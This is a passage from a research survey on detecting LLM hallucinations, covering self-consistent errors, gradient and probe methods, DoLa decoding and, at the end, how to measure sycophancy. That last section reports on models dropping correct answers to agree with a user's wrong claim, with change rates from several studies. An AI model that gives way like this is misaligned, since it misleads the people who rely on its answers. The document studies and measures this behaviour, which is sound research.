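If each of the four models is wrong on 20% of questions, they all give the same wrong answer to 2.6% of questions when s = 0.6 and to 13% when s = 0.9. In the experiment, the panel never agreed on a wrong answer to the 60 competition mathematics problems. It agreed on a wrong answer to 3% of the questions in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and to 14.3% in MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question. The panel got only 46% of the MMLU-Pro questions right, which is surprisingly low for such models, so a better setup might produce fewer unanimous errors.

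### Testing how fragile an answer is

Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, looked for a way to detect "stubborn" errors without a second model. They suppose that a model learns most true facts from many contexts, so small changes to its parameters hardly affect those facts. They think stubborn errors come from memorising a few poor examples and are easier to disturb.

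To test an answer, they first find the name or other key term in it. They then compute a gradient, which shows how changes to the parameters of the model's last layer would affect the probability of that term. Next they add random noise to the numbers that represent the question and compute the gradient again. The score is

score = length of first gradient × (1 − similarity of the two gradients)

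If the first gradient has length 2 and the similarity is 0.4, the score is 1.2, which suggests an error. If the length is 0.5 and the similarity is 0.9, the score is only 0.05.

Liew and colleagues tested the method on questions for which five sampled answers largely agreed. Across two Llama models and three datasets, its AUROC was 0.70 to 0.78, the best result in all six cases. Its lead over the next-best method ranged from 0.005 to 0.12. In one case, semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.76, which it couldn't have done if the samples had all agreed, so this test set was easier than Tan and colleagues' set of self-consistent errors.

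The ranking also depends on how the answers are graded. On the full datasets, the gradient method was best in all 12 combinations of model and dataset when answers were graded by similarity of meaning, but in only six when they were graded by word overlap.

The proposed explanation is less convincing than the detection results. The theory concerns small disturbances, but the standard noise was 8 to 47 times as large as the numbers it disturbed, so the altered input can hardly have represented the same question. Changing the amount of noise a thousandfold usually made little difference, so the score may work for another reason. For example, the first gradient tends to be longer when the model gives the key term a lower probability. Liew and colleagues warn that the method may also flag rare but true facts, which a model may likewise have learned from only a few examples.

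### The "detectability gap"

Darshan, A and colleagues (2026), in *The Detectability Gap*, sampled three answers per question from four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They call an error a "ghost" if at least two of the three answers match and "flickering" if all three differ. Disagreement between samples detected flickering errors with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.96, but ghosts with an AUROC of 0.34 to 0.55.

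Darshan and colleagues point out that this gap is largely circular, because agreement both defines the groups and serves as the detector. They therefore kept the groups and tried two other detectors, one based on the words that full responses shared and one based on embeddings. The gap shrank to between 0.08 and 0.29 but remained in every case. However, both detectors still measured how much the same three responses varied. In a stricter check on one model, Darshan and colleagues used nine samples to define the groups and another nine to test detection. The gap held on two datasets but nearly vanished on PopQA.

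The criteria for a ghost are also much looser than those for a self-consistent error. Two matching answers out of three are enough, and any response without the right answer counts as a hallucination. One of the examples given is a model saying three times that it can't tell which of several cathedrals the question means. Matching the answers by mutual entailment cut the share of ghosts among one model's PopQA errors from 65% to 20%.

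The most promising method in the study applies to diffusion models, which fill in a masked text over many steps. A classifier used the moment when each answer token became fixed and the model's confidence around that moment. It detected ghosts from a single response with an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.79. That is better than guessing, but the method doesn't help with ordinary language models, which write one token after another.

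The study also supports the idea that repeated errors are often specific to one model. When asked for Dickens's last, unfinished novel, the diffusion model LLaDA answered *Bleak House* three times, while another diffusion model, Dream, gave three different wrong answers. Both models were wrong on 347 questions. LLaDA repeated its wrong answer on 248 of these, but Dream repeated its own on only 67 of the 248.

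### Where repeated errors come from

Tan and colleagues suggest that self-consistent errors may come from common misconceptions in the training data or from biases introduced by later training, but they didn't test either explanation. Xu and colleagues tested the effect of misconceptions using artificial training data. Confident errors became more common when a larger share of the data was false, and when the false statements were consistent with one another. This supports the first explanation, but it doesn't show how many errors in ordinary models arise this way.

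Models can also learn to repeat wrong answers from accurate training data. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, trained small models on accurate profiles of invented people. They varied how strongly a surname predicted facts such as a person's birthplace, much as a surname ending in "-kov" might suggest Russia, then asked the models about people who weren't in the training data. Some hallucination detectors worked well when the link was weak, but most, including probes, failed when surnames predicted the facts 90% of the time, because the models confidently guessed from the name. Training the models to say "I don't know" about unfamiliar people also became less effective as the link grew stronger, and models with a billion parameters did no better than those with 100 million.

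For ordinary models, the evidence is only correlational. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-5 and three other models questions from SimpleQA and checked how often each question's subjects appeared in the same Wikipedia articles as the model's answer. Models repeated their answers more when the subjects and answer appeared together more often. For the two smaller models, most detectors were barely better than guessing in the group with the strongest associations. Popularity alone seems to be a poor explanation, since Darshan and colleagues found that the popularity of a question's subject didn't predict ghosts on PopQA.

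These causes would need different remedies. If an error comes from a few poor examples, it may be fragile enough for the gradient method to detect, and a model with different training data may not share it. An error that fits a widespread misconception or association could be as stable as a correct answer, and other models could easily learn it too. The gradient method's results fit this to some extent, since its AUROC on TruthfulQA's misconception questions was 0.66 to 0.70, lower than on most of the other datasets. For errors of this kind, checking a reliable source is probably better than asking another model.

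## Whether hidden layers reveal a hallucination

When a model answers "India" to the rice question, its hidden states could reveal the error in two ways. They might favour China, the right answer, or they might show that "India" is wrong without indicating a better answer. Evidence for one doesn't establish the other. For example, if a model makes up a birthplace for someone who never appeared in its training data, its hidden states may look like those of a guess, but they can't contain the true birthplace.

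### Right answers that the model never gives

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested the first claim. They define a model's knowledge of a fact as its ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. For a single question,

K = (pairs of a right and a wrong answer in which the right one scores higher) / (all such pairs)

Like AUROC, K measures how often a score ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one, but only among the candidate answers to one question. K depends on which score is used. An external score uses only the model's output probabilities. Gekhman and colleagues tried three: the probability of writing the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability of "True" when the model is asked whether the answer is correct. Their internal score comes from a linear probe that reads the hidden state after the question and a candidate answer.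 They say a model has *hidden knowledge* if the internal score gives a clearly higher average K than every external score.

One question asks which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. Gemma-2-9B usually answered "BMW", which makes an engine called B58.

| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
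| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

Pairing each of the two right candidates with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The probability of writing the answer orders three pairs correctly (K = 0.375), the probability of "True" orders five (0.625), and the probe orders all eight (1). But a probe that ranks candidates perfectly may still be unable to judge one answer by itself. This probe gave every candidate less than 0.5, so using it as a yes-or-no detector would have meant rejecting the right answers along with the wrong ones.

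The full study had about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers and added the right one if it was missing. The probe beat every external score for every model and type of question, and its K was on average 40% higher than that of the best one. The gap was 57% for Gemma-2-9B, 14% for Llama-3-8B and, if the average weights the three models equally, about 49% for Mistral-7B. Llama's gap was small because asking it whether an answer was true already worked fairly well.

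For 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 sampled answers was right. In 9% of all questions, the model never produced the right answer, but the probe still ranked it above every wrong one. The share fell to 7.2% when Gekhman and colleagues counted only cases where the model also had less than a 1% probability of writing the right answer.

Some of these cases may be luck. If a question has ten different wrong candidates, a random ranking puts the right answer first one time in eleven. The probe was also trained on about 2,000 labelled questions of the same four types, while the external scores involved no training. Part of the gap may therefore come from what the probe learned about typical record labels or authors. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) found a similar gap for economic statistics, where the advantage also came from a readout trained on labelled examples, though only a few dozen.

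Choosing the sampled answer with the highest probe score raised average accuracy only slightly, from 21.2% under greedy decoding to 23.7%. A majority vote reached 22.0%. If the right answer had always been among the candidates, accuracy would have reached 32.0%. Gemma, the model with the largest gap, gained only one percentage point from the probe.

### Right answers just below the top, and facts that need the right prompt

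The right answer can also rank just below the wrong one a model gives. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that names Seattle as the capital of Washington state while giving Olympia a high probability. On questions from DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia, Llama-3-8B's most probable token matched the right answer 17.2% of the time, and at least one of its five most probable tokens matched it 57.9% of the time.

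The second figure probably overstates the model's knowledge. Tao and colleagues counted a token as a match if it shared three consecutive characters with the answer, so "ring" would count for "Springfield". In a more convincing test, they checked full answers after blocking the reply "unsure", which the prompt had allowed. On questions about the most common subjects, accuracy rose from 9.8% to 13.6% for Llama-3-8B and from 11.2% to 23.0% for Llama-3-70B. The models could therefore have answered more of these questions correctly, though blocking "unsure" presumably produced new wrong answers too. None of this is hidden knowledge in Gekhman and colleagues' sense, because anyone who can see the output probabilities can find these answers.

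In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem in much stronger models without looking at hidden states. They gave each model a Wikipedia passage that stopped just before a fact and checked whether the model could supply the missing name or date. If it could, they called the fact encoded. They then asked four questions about the fact, two of them in reverse. For example, a model may correctly name the Boardwalk club as the place where Oasis played its first gig, but fail to answer "Oasis" when asked which famous band played its first gig there.

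The strongest models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, had encoded 95% to 98% of the 2,150 facts. They failed to recall 26% to 34% of the facts without reasoning first, and 11% to 12% with reasoning. Part of the gap between encoding and recall follows from the definitions, since a fact counted as encoded if the model passed one of two completion tasks, but as known only if it answered all four questions correctly. Still, with reasoning, models recalled 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly, and at most 20% of those they hadn't encoded, a difference that is hard to explain if they were only guessing better.

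Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right prompt might have brought out the hidden knowledge found in earlier studies. This seems plausible for many facts. Models do store answers that they fail to give, but researchers may not always need a probe to find them.

### Truth probes and how well they transfer

The second claim, that hidden states reveal when a stated answer is false, became popular with *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* by Azaria and Mitchell (2023). They trained a small neural network on a model's activations for true and false statements, and it could tell the two apart. *Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites this work as evidence that hidden states can track whether a statement is true even when the output is false and overconfident.

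Orgad and colleagues (2024) developed the idea in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*. According to *Geometry of Divergence* (2026), they found that information about truth is concentrated in specific tokens and also predicts the type of error. Their probes transferred between similar tasks, such as two sets of factual questions, but not between different kinds of task. Even the successful transfer may depend little on hidden states. Li, Ma and Wang (2026) note in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* that the probes generalised only slightly better than a baseline that used the model's output scores.

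*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes trained on different tasks mostly pointed in different directions and transferred only when their directions were similar. "Orthogonal" is a strong word for this, because the threshold was a cosine similarity of 0.5, or an angle of 60 degrees rather than 90.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that, in Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one of five types of truth worked well on the other four but failed to detect lies told to please the user. A probe trained on all the types together, including those lies, did well on every one. Poor transfer therefore doesn't prove that there is no common signal, because a probe trained on a narrow set may rely on something else. A tester can't easily tell in advance which errors the training set has left out, so a probe needs testing on the kind of question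 it will face.

### How much hidden states add to the output

Even a probe that works may be detecting something the tester could have measured from the output, such as the model's confidence. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, Carmichael (2026) found that controlling for output confidence removed 60.3% of the probe signal on average across 14 models. The remaining signal wasn't recoverable from the output, and its size depended on the model's architecture and training.

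Li and colleagues measured how much the hidden state improves a detector that already uses the question, the answer's text, the token probabilities and the agreement among samples. When Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B had to recall the catalogue codes of security weaknesses and attack techniques, adding the hidden state raised the AUROC by only about 0.004. This is weak evidence that the hidden state adds little, because the code alone gave an AUROC of 0.98 for Qwen, which left almost no room for improvement. On multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, where there was more room, the gain was about 0.039 for Llama.

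A comparison with a single output signal can make hidden states look more useful than they are. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, reported that a direction in the hidden states detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.693, compared with 0.578 for the answer's probability. That probability is one of several signals Li and colleagues combined, so the result doesn't show how much the direction would add to all of them. The work now has a more sceptical title, *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*.

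A probe can also succeed by recognising hard questions. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues trained probes to predict from the question whether a model would answer correctly. On standard tests, a probe on another model's hidden states did about as well as one on the model's own. They suggest this is because models tend to get the same questions right. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared a probe with simple features of the prompt, including the category of question. The hidden state improved predictions of correctness by 2.4 percentage points overall and made them 2.5 points worse on obscure questions, but both differences were within the noise.

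That study also gives a reason to expect this. The model itself determines whether it refuses or makes something up, so its hidden states must encode that choice. They needn't encode whether an answer is correct, because that depends on how the answer relates to the world.

### Recall or truth

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue more specifically that hidden states mainly show whether a model is recalling stored associations, not whether the result is true. A model asked for the birthplace of Brenda Johnston, about whom it has learned nothing, may invent "Portland", which they call an *unassociated hallucination*. If asked for Barack Obama's birthplace, it may answer "Chicago" because the two names often occur together in its training data. The model produces this *associated hallucination* in much the same way as it would produce the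 correct answer, Honolulu.

Researchers asked Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B for people's parents, spouses and dates of birth. To sort the wrong answers, they stopped the words after the person's name from attending to the name and measured how much the model's output changed. They classed an error as associated if the output changed more than the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

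Earlier research found that models typically recall a fact in three steps. Early layers build up information about the subject, middle layers carry it to the last token, and upper layers extract the answer. Cheang and colleagues intervened at each step by corrupting the hidden states of the subject's name, blocking attention from the name to the last token over five layers at a time, and corrupting the hidden state of the last token. The interventions that strongly changed correct answers also strongly changed associated errors, while unassociated errors depended much less on the name.

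The attention result was bound to come out this way, because blocking attention also defined the groups. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this and regard the other two interventions as independent checks, but they may not be fully independent. Corrupting a hidden state can shift a sharply peaked probability distribution more than one that is already spread out, and the model was more confident in its associated errors. The sorting may therefore have partly selected confident errors, whatever their cause.

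The AUROCs for telling each kind of error from correct answers were:

| Detector | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probe on the person's name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
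| Agreement among five samples | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.84 |

Associated errors were also more common for well-known people. Among the least-viewed Wikipedia subjects, 1% of Llama's answers were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. Among the most-viewed, the figures were 14% and 34%. A detector that works well on obscure subjects may therefore miss many more errors on the subjects people usually ask about.

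Training a model to refuse also worked poorly for associated errors. After training on unassociated errors, Llama refused 82% of new questions that had led to unassociated errors, but only 28% of those that had led to associated errors. It also refused 29.5% of the questions it had answered correctly. After training on associated errors, it refused only 33% of new questions that had led to associated errors.

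No direct rebuttal seems to have appeared, but there are reasons to be cautious about the strongest form of the argument. An AUROC of 0.69 is poor but better than guessing, so Llama's hidden states carry some information about associated errors. The last-token probe read only the top layer, although other studies have found middle layers more informative. It also evaluated single answers, whereas Gekhman and colleagues' probe compared candidates for the same question. In the Volvo case, "BMW" looks like an error that comes from a real association, yet their probe ranked both right answers above it. This is only one example, but comparing candidates may reveal errors that look normal on their own.

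Cheang and colleagues' account fits both Wang and colleagues' surname experiment and the weaker results of Tan and colleagues' probes on self-consistent errors. At least for models with around 8 billion parameters, the evidence supports the more modest claim that probes detect guessing much better than they detect falsehood.

### DoLa: using the layers to correct the answer

If factual knowledge emerges in the later layers, a program could favour the answers whose probability rises most on the way up. This is the idea behind DoLa (short for "decoding by contrasting layers"), which Chuang and colleagues introduced in 2023. For each new token, DoLa uses the logit lens to read the probabilities at several earlier layers and picks the layer that differs most from the final one. It then scores each token x as

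score(x) = log (q_final(x) / q_early(x))

and turns the scores back into probabilities. Suppose the final layer gives India 0.48 and China 0.45, and the chosen earlier layer gives them 0.24 and 0.05. India's probability has doubled but China's has grown ninefold, so DoLa gives China 9/11, or 0.82. Tokens with less than a tenth of the top token's final probability are left out. Otherwise a token that rose from one in a billion to one in a million would beat both countries.

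DoLa can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. If the probability of the right answer, China, rises from 0.11 in an earlier layer to 0.55 in the final layer, while India's rises from 0.04 to 0.40, DoLa picks India because its probability grew tenfold and China's grew only fivefold.

In the original tests, DoLa improved the TruthfulQA scores of Meta's first LLaMA models by 12 to 17 percentage points. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, retested DoLa on ten models, tuning the settings for each. The table shows seven of them. The first measure is how often the model gave the right option the highest score, and the second is the share of the total score that went to right options.

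| Model | Right option first, without → with DoLa | Score on right options, without → with DoLa |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 26% → 32% | 41% → 52% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 23% → 26% | 37% → 52% |
| Llama 2 7B | 29% → 29% | 43% → 44% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32% → 32% | 49% → 49% |
| Mistral 7B | 32% → 32% | 48% → 48% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 39% → 37% | 58% → 51% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 44% → 39% | 63% → 46% |

Only Llama 1 and Pythia clearly improved, and Pythia got worse on a second benchmark. Da Silva and colleagues also found that the original scoring wrongly added up DoLa's raw scores without first turning them into probabilities, which could favour or penalise an option just for being longer. Correct scoring lowers Llama 1's result on the second measure from 64% to 52%.

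They suggest that the failures occur because, in the models they examined, the probabilities of right and wrong options were both low in the early layers and then rose sharply at the same layer. Comparing the final layer with an early one therefore does little to identify the right option. *PruneCD* (2025) adds that DoLa often picks the earliest layer available, which makes the contrast weak. It proposes comparing the full model with a weakened version that skips eight middle layers and runs the rest. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) keeps DoLa's comparison with an earlier layer but uses attention to choose that layer.

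DoLa hasn't done better on chat models. *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Sun, 2026) tested DoLa with seven different layer settings on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The best scored 60.0% on 200 TruthfulQA questions, compared with 61.0% for greedy decoding. A difference of two questions means nothing by itself, and the study used a reimplementation of DoLa, but there was no sign of the large gains reported in early work. Asking the model to reason step by step raised the score by 12 points.

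### Which hallucinations a mismatch can reveal

Hidden states are most reliable at revealing inventions, which are errors made when the model has no relevant association to draw on. These errors are also the easiest to detect from the model's output. For Llama, the best probe in Cheang and colleagues' tests scored 0.93 on them, while the probability of the answer scored 0.86 without any training. Using hidden states may be worthwhile if the model is open and labelled examples are available, but it isn't essential.

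Layers are least likely to disagree when the error comes from a real association or a common misconception. They can then support the wrong answer much as they would a right one, so their agreement doesn't show that the answer is correct.

A mismatch between a model's hidden states and its output could help most when the model has stored a fact but fails to recall it, because the hidden states may indicate the right answer as well as show that the output is wrong. To find the right answer this way, a tester needs a trained probe and a list of candidates that includes it. It is usually easier to let a strong model reason first or to ask it in a different way, and both methods also work on closed models.

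Most of this evidence comes from probes, not from the share of layers that agree with the output. Xie and colleagues found less agreement on wrong reasoning paths, but they tested models from 2023 on true-or-false problems. DoLa is the closest test on factual questions, and results with it suggest that disagreement in the early layers is weak evidence of an error. Anyone who wants to use the layer score to detect false facts should first check, on questions with known answers, that it improves detection over using the answer's probability alone.

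## Measuring sycophancy as a change of answer under user pressure

A sycophancy test compares a model's answers with and without pressure from the user:

1. Ask the question plainly and keep only the questions that the model answers correctly.
2. Choose a wrong answer for each of them.
3. Put pressure on the model. In a *paired-prompt test*, the tester asks again in a fresh conversation, with a user cue such as "I think the answer is India" next to the question. In a *pushback test*, the user objects after the model has answered.
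4. Count how often the model switches to the user's answer. If the user objected without naming another answer, count how often the model drops the correct one.

If a model answers 100 questions correctly and adopts the user's wrong answer on 30 of them, its change rate is 30%.

Sharma and colleagues used both kinds of test in 2023 and found sycophancy in all five assistants they studied. In the FlipFlop experiment, from the same year, researchers challenged ten models on seven tasks by asking only "Are you sure?" The models changed 46% of their answers on average, according to *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026). Yao and colleagues report that models in early pushback tests lost 10% to 80% of their correct answers, depending on the model and the wording. This wide range suggests that the change rate depends on much more than how sycophantic a model is.

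### Gap, push and flip

The change rate mixes the influence of the cue with the model's firmness. In October 2026, Yao and colleagues separated them by reading the probabilities of the answer letters in multiple-choice questions. With natural logarithms,

gap = log p(model's own answer) − log p(suggested answer)

push = gap without the cue − gap with the cue

The gap without the cue is the model's firmness on that question. A *flip* occurs when the suggested answer becomes the most probable one.

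Suppose, for illustration, that the same cue produces a push of 1.83 on two questions the model gets right. This push makes the suggested answer about 6.2 times as likely as before, relative to the correct one.

| | Firmly held answer | Loosely held answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct against suggested, without the cue | 0.70 to 0.10 | 0.40 to 0.30 |
| Gap without the cue | 1.95 | 0.29 |
| Gap with the cue | 0.12 | −1.54 |
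| Correct against suggested, with the cue | 0.42 to 0.38 | 0.12 to 0.58 |
| Result | holds | flips |

The fourth row assumes that the other options keep their probabilities.

A flip to the suggested answer requires a push at least as large as the original gap. The push is the original gap minus the gap with the cue, and that second gap is zero or negative when the suggested answer comes out on top. A push this large doesn't always cause a flip, because a third answer may be on top.

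Yao and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints (saved copies of a model from different stages of training) from five lineages of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They took questions from MMLU, TruthfulQA, the science exam set ARC-Challenge and Sharma and colleagues' study. When the user said "I think the answer is X", the push differed by at most a factor of two or three between a model's loosest and firmest answers, while the gap grew several-fold. The flip rate therefore fell steeply as firmness rose.

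Post-training multiplied the typical lead of a model's answer over the alternatives by about 2 to 20, but accuracy rose by only a few points on most datasets. The released models changed their answers less often than their base versions, although user pressure pushed them no less. Their larger leads also protected wrong answers from correction. A fair comparison therefore groups questions by the size of the lead and compares models within each group.

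Outside testers usually can't read these probabilities for closed models, but they can use resampling consistency as a rough substitute. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) asked eleven closed models whether the narrators of 240 short accounts had acted wrongly, and sampled 21 answers per account. They then replayed the conversation with and without a line such as "I'm fairly confident this was acceptable". Across ten of the models, the share of verdicts changed by the line was about 40 percentage points higher when the samples had been closely divided than when all 21 had agreed. For Claude Sonnet 5, the line's effect was 92 points on ten divided accounts and 25.5 points on average.

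The same line changed Sonnet 5's verdict 17.5 points more often even on accounts where all 21 samples had agreed. These accounts were by far the most common, so they contributed about half of the total effect in the three models whose verdicts the opinion changed most.

### Which stage of training makes a model give way

Pretraining on a large body of text produces a *base model*. Developers then usually train it on example conversations (*supervised fine-tuning*) and on judgements of which of two answers is better (*preference optimisation*). Sharma and colleagues traced sycophancy to preference optimisation, because people and the models trained on their ratings sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with the user to a correct one.

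Yao and colleagues found that base models already defer to claims in the prompt. Every base model they tested gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger described as almost always wrong. They made ten comparisons between such cues on each dataset, and the released model favored the same cue as its base model in 196 of 200 cases. Later training mostly changed the size of the differences.

The results were different when the user pushed back with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". The three base models that could be tested mostly kept their answers, dropping at most 20% in each group of equally firm answers, except for Qwen2.5 on its least firm answers. Every later checkpoint dropped a larger share of its answers than its base model did at the same firmness. Supervised fine-tuning was enough to cause this increase, and preference optimisation reduced it in the Tülu-3 models.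 Models dropped firmer answers less often, but the released models still dropped between 6% and 52% of their firmest answers.

Naming an alternative changed answers more often. When the user replied to the model's answer with "I think the answer is X", the later checkpoints changed 61% to 100% of their correct answers, compared with 12% to 52% when the same sentence was in the original prompt. Most of these models changed firm answers almost as often as loose ones. Qwen2.5 Instruct was an exception and changed only about a quarter of its firmest answers.

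In newer models, pushback isn't always the stronger kind of pressure. *Talked Out of the Truth* (Islam, Okuyama and colleagues, 2026) gave questions about images to five models that reason before answering, and had the user assert a wrong answer in five different ways. The table gives the average share of correct answers that the models changed to the user's.

| Model | Claim in the prompt | Claim after the answer |
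|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4 | 59.6% | 54.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 43.4% | 44.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1% | 51.2% |
| Grok 4.2 Reasoning | 36.9% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.0% | 23.6% |

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, November 2026) seems to contradict the finding that base models keep their answers under pressure. The study ran three benchmarks on every main training stage of three open models. One was SycEval, which counts the correct answers a model abandons after objections that escalate from simple doubt to a citation supporting a wrong answer.

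| Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference optimisation | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |

The base models gave way to user pressure the most on this test. Across all three benchmarks, the models' sycophancy scores after supervised fine-tuning were at least 92% of their scores after preference optimisation, which raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons. Both studies are therefore evidence against preference optimisation as the main source of sycophancy, but their results for base models conflict.

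The results probably differ partly because the studies used different kinds of objection. Tülu 3 is built on Llama-3.1 8B, which Yao and colleagues also tested. That base model mostly resisted a bare objection but flipped about half the time when the user named an alternative, not far from the 59% in the table. Base models may also change their answers in a second turn whatever the user writes, and a study without a neutral comparison would count those changes as sycophancy.

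In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) inserted a verdict on a moral question into the conversation as if the model had given it, then had the user either disagree or make a neutral remark. At the end of OLMo-3 7B's first pretraining stage, the model abandoned 46% of these verdicts even after the neutral remark. Huang and Cai therefore subtracted the rate after neutral remarks from the rate after disagreement.

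Even after this correction, most of the 30 model lineages abandoned verdicts under user pressure before post-training. In OLMo-3 7B, the extra rate of abandoned verdicts rose from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 training steps, just as the developers began mixing instruction data into late pretraining. A recent "base model" may therefore already have learned from instructions and replies. This can't fully explain the effect, because Apertus 8B was also pretrained on instruction-style text, yet its rate stayed low until supervised fine-tuning raised it from 10 to 27 points.

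Huang and Cai also looked at which questions make a model yield. Two models trained from the same base could yield at similar average rates but on different questions. In one account, someone put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. An opposing opinion raised Hermes-3's chance of abandoning the inserted verdict on this account from 12% to 94%. For Meta's Llama-3.1 Instruct, which has the same base, the chance rose only from 49% to 60%.

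They then listed the 20% of questions on which Tülu-3 70B yielded most. Of the questions on a list from the model's previous training stage, 90% were also on this list, compared with 50% for a list from a sibling model and 20% expected by chance. Testers who want to reuse a set of difficult questions should therefore check it on each new model.

### Controls that separate pressure from everything else

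The most basic control is to run the second turn without pressure. Huang and Zhang delete the user's objection and leave the rest of the conversation unchanged. Yao and colleagues include the reply "Please give your final answer" as a reference. Sampling several answers in each condition also helps, because greedy decoding would hide a model's tendency to change its answer under pressure in, say, 20% of samples.

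For a cue in the prompt, the equivalent control is a sentence that mentions the same option without endorsing it, such as "One of the listed options is B". In Yao and colleagues' tests, a neutral mention had between half and all of the effect of a professor's statement, and a third to three quarters of the effect of the strongest cue, "I insist the answer is B". Much of what looks like deference may therefore be a response to seeing the letter B just before choosing a letter. To measure the effect of the user's opinion, a tester should subtract the effect of the neutral mention.

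Harmless rewordings of the question provide another baseline. Suppose that rewording changes 10 of 100 correct answers, 4 of them to the wrong answer that the user will later suggest. If the user's cue then moves 30 answers to that option, the cue accounts for only about 26 of those changes. The wording of the cue should also be varied. Islam and colleagues wrote three further versions of each kind of pressure and found that differences in log-odds were 2.1 times as large between kinds as between versions of one kind, so the kind of pressure mattered more than the exact wording. They didn't test harmless rewordings of the question, so this ratio doesn't show how the effect of pressure compares with that of rewording.

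Suggesting right answers as well as wrong ones tests whether a model follows the user selectively. Gupta and colleagues had the user object to Qwen2.5-3B's answers and suggest different ones. The model adopted a wrong suggestion on 43.5% of the questions it had first answered correctly, and a right suggestion on 77.8% of those it had answered incorrectly. The model may be able to recognise a good correction, but its wrong answers may also be easier to change than its right ones. A combined rate would hide the difference and would depend on how many questions the model had first got right and wrong.

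Conditions can also differ in ways the tester didn't intend. SycEval reported that objections made before the model answers cause more sycophancy than later ones, 61.75% against 56.52% on mathematics problems. Gupta and colleagues noticed that, at the two mildest levels of pressure, only the early objections named an answer. Small open models followed the user 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points more often when the objection named an answer. When both objections named one, the later objection was more effective in three of five tests. Because SycEval tested commercial models, Gupta and colleagues couldn't establish how much of its result this difference in wording explains.

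The placement of the instruction to reply with a single letter can affect how often a model gives way. Moving it from the user's objection to the original question raised the rate of giving way by 19.0 points in Qwen2.5-3B and lowered it by 7.8 points in Qwen3-4B. The wording also differed slightly between the two positions, but a simple effect of wording should have moved both rates in the same direction.

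No single form of pressure gives a reliable ranking of models. Huang and Zhang found almost no correlation (−0.01 on average) between how far an opposing opinion moved a model and how far a bare challenge did. Compared with the control, the opinion raised the share of verdicts that GPT-5-mini changed by 38.1 percentage points, while a mild challenge raised it by only 4.7. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13.1 and 21.7 points. A report that one model is "less sycophantic" than another should therefore name the kind of pressure.

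### When changing an answer is justified

A model that never changed its answers would get a perfect score on all these tests, but it would also ignore good corrections. Bayes' rule gives a standard for how far a claim should move it. In terms of log-odds,

justified push = log (chance of the claim if the suggested answer is right / chance of the claim if the model's own answer is right)

Suppose a question has four options, and the user is right with probability r and otherwise picks evenly among the three wrong ones. The justified push is then log(3r / (1 − r)). For a user who is right two thirds of the time, this is log 6, or 1.79, which is close to the push in the worked example. If the model had information that the user was this reliable, giving up the loosely held answer and keeping the firmly held one would be correct. The justified push is zero for a user who guesses at random. For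 a user who is right 10% of the time, it is −1.10, so the user's claim should lower the probability of the option it names.

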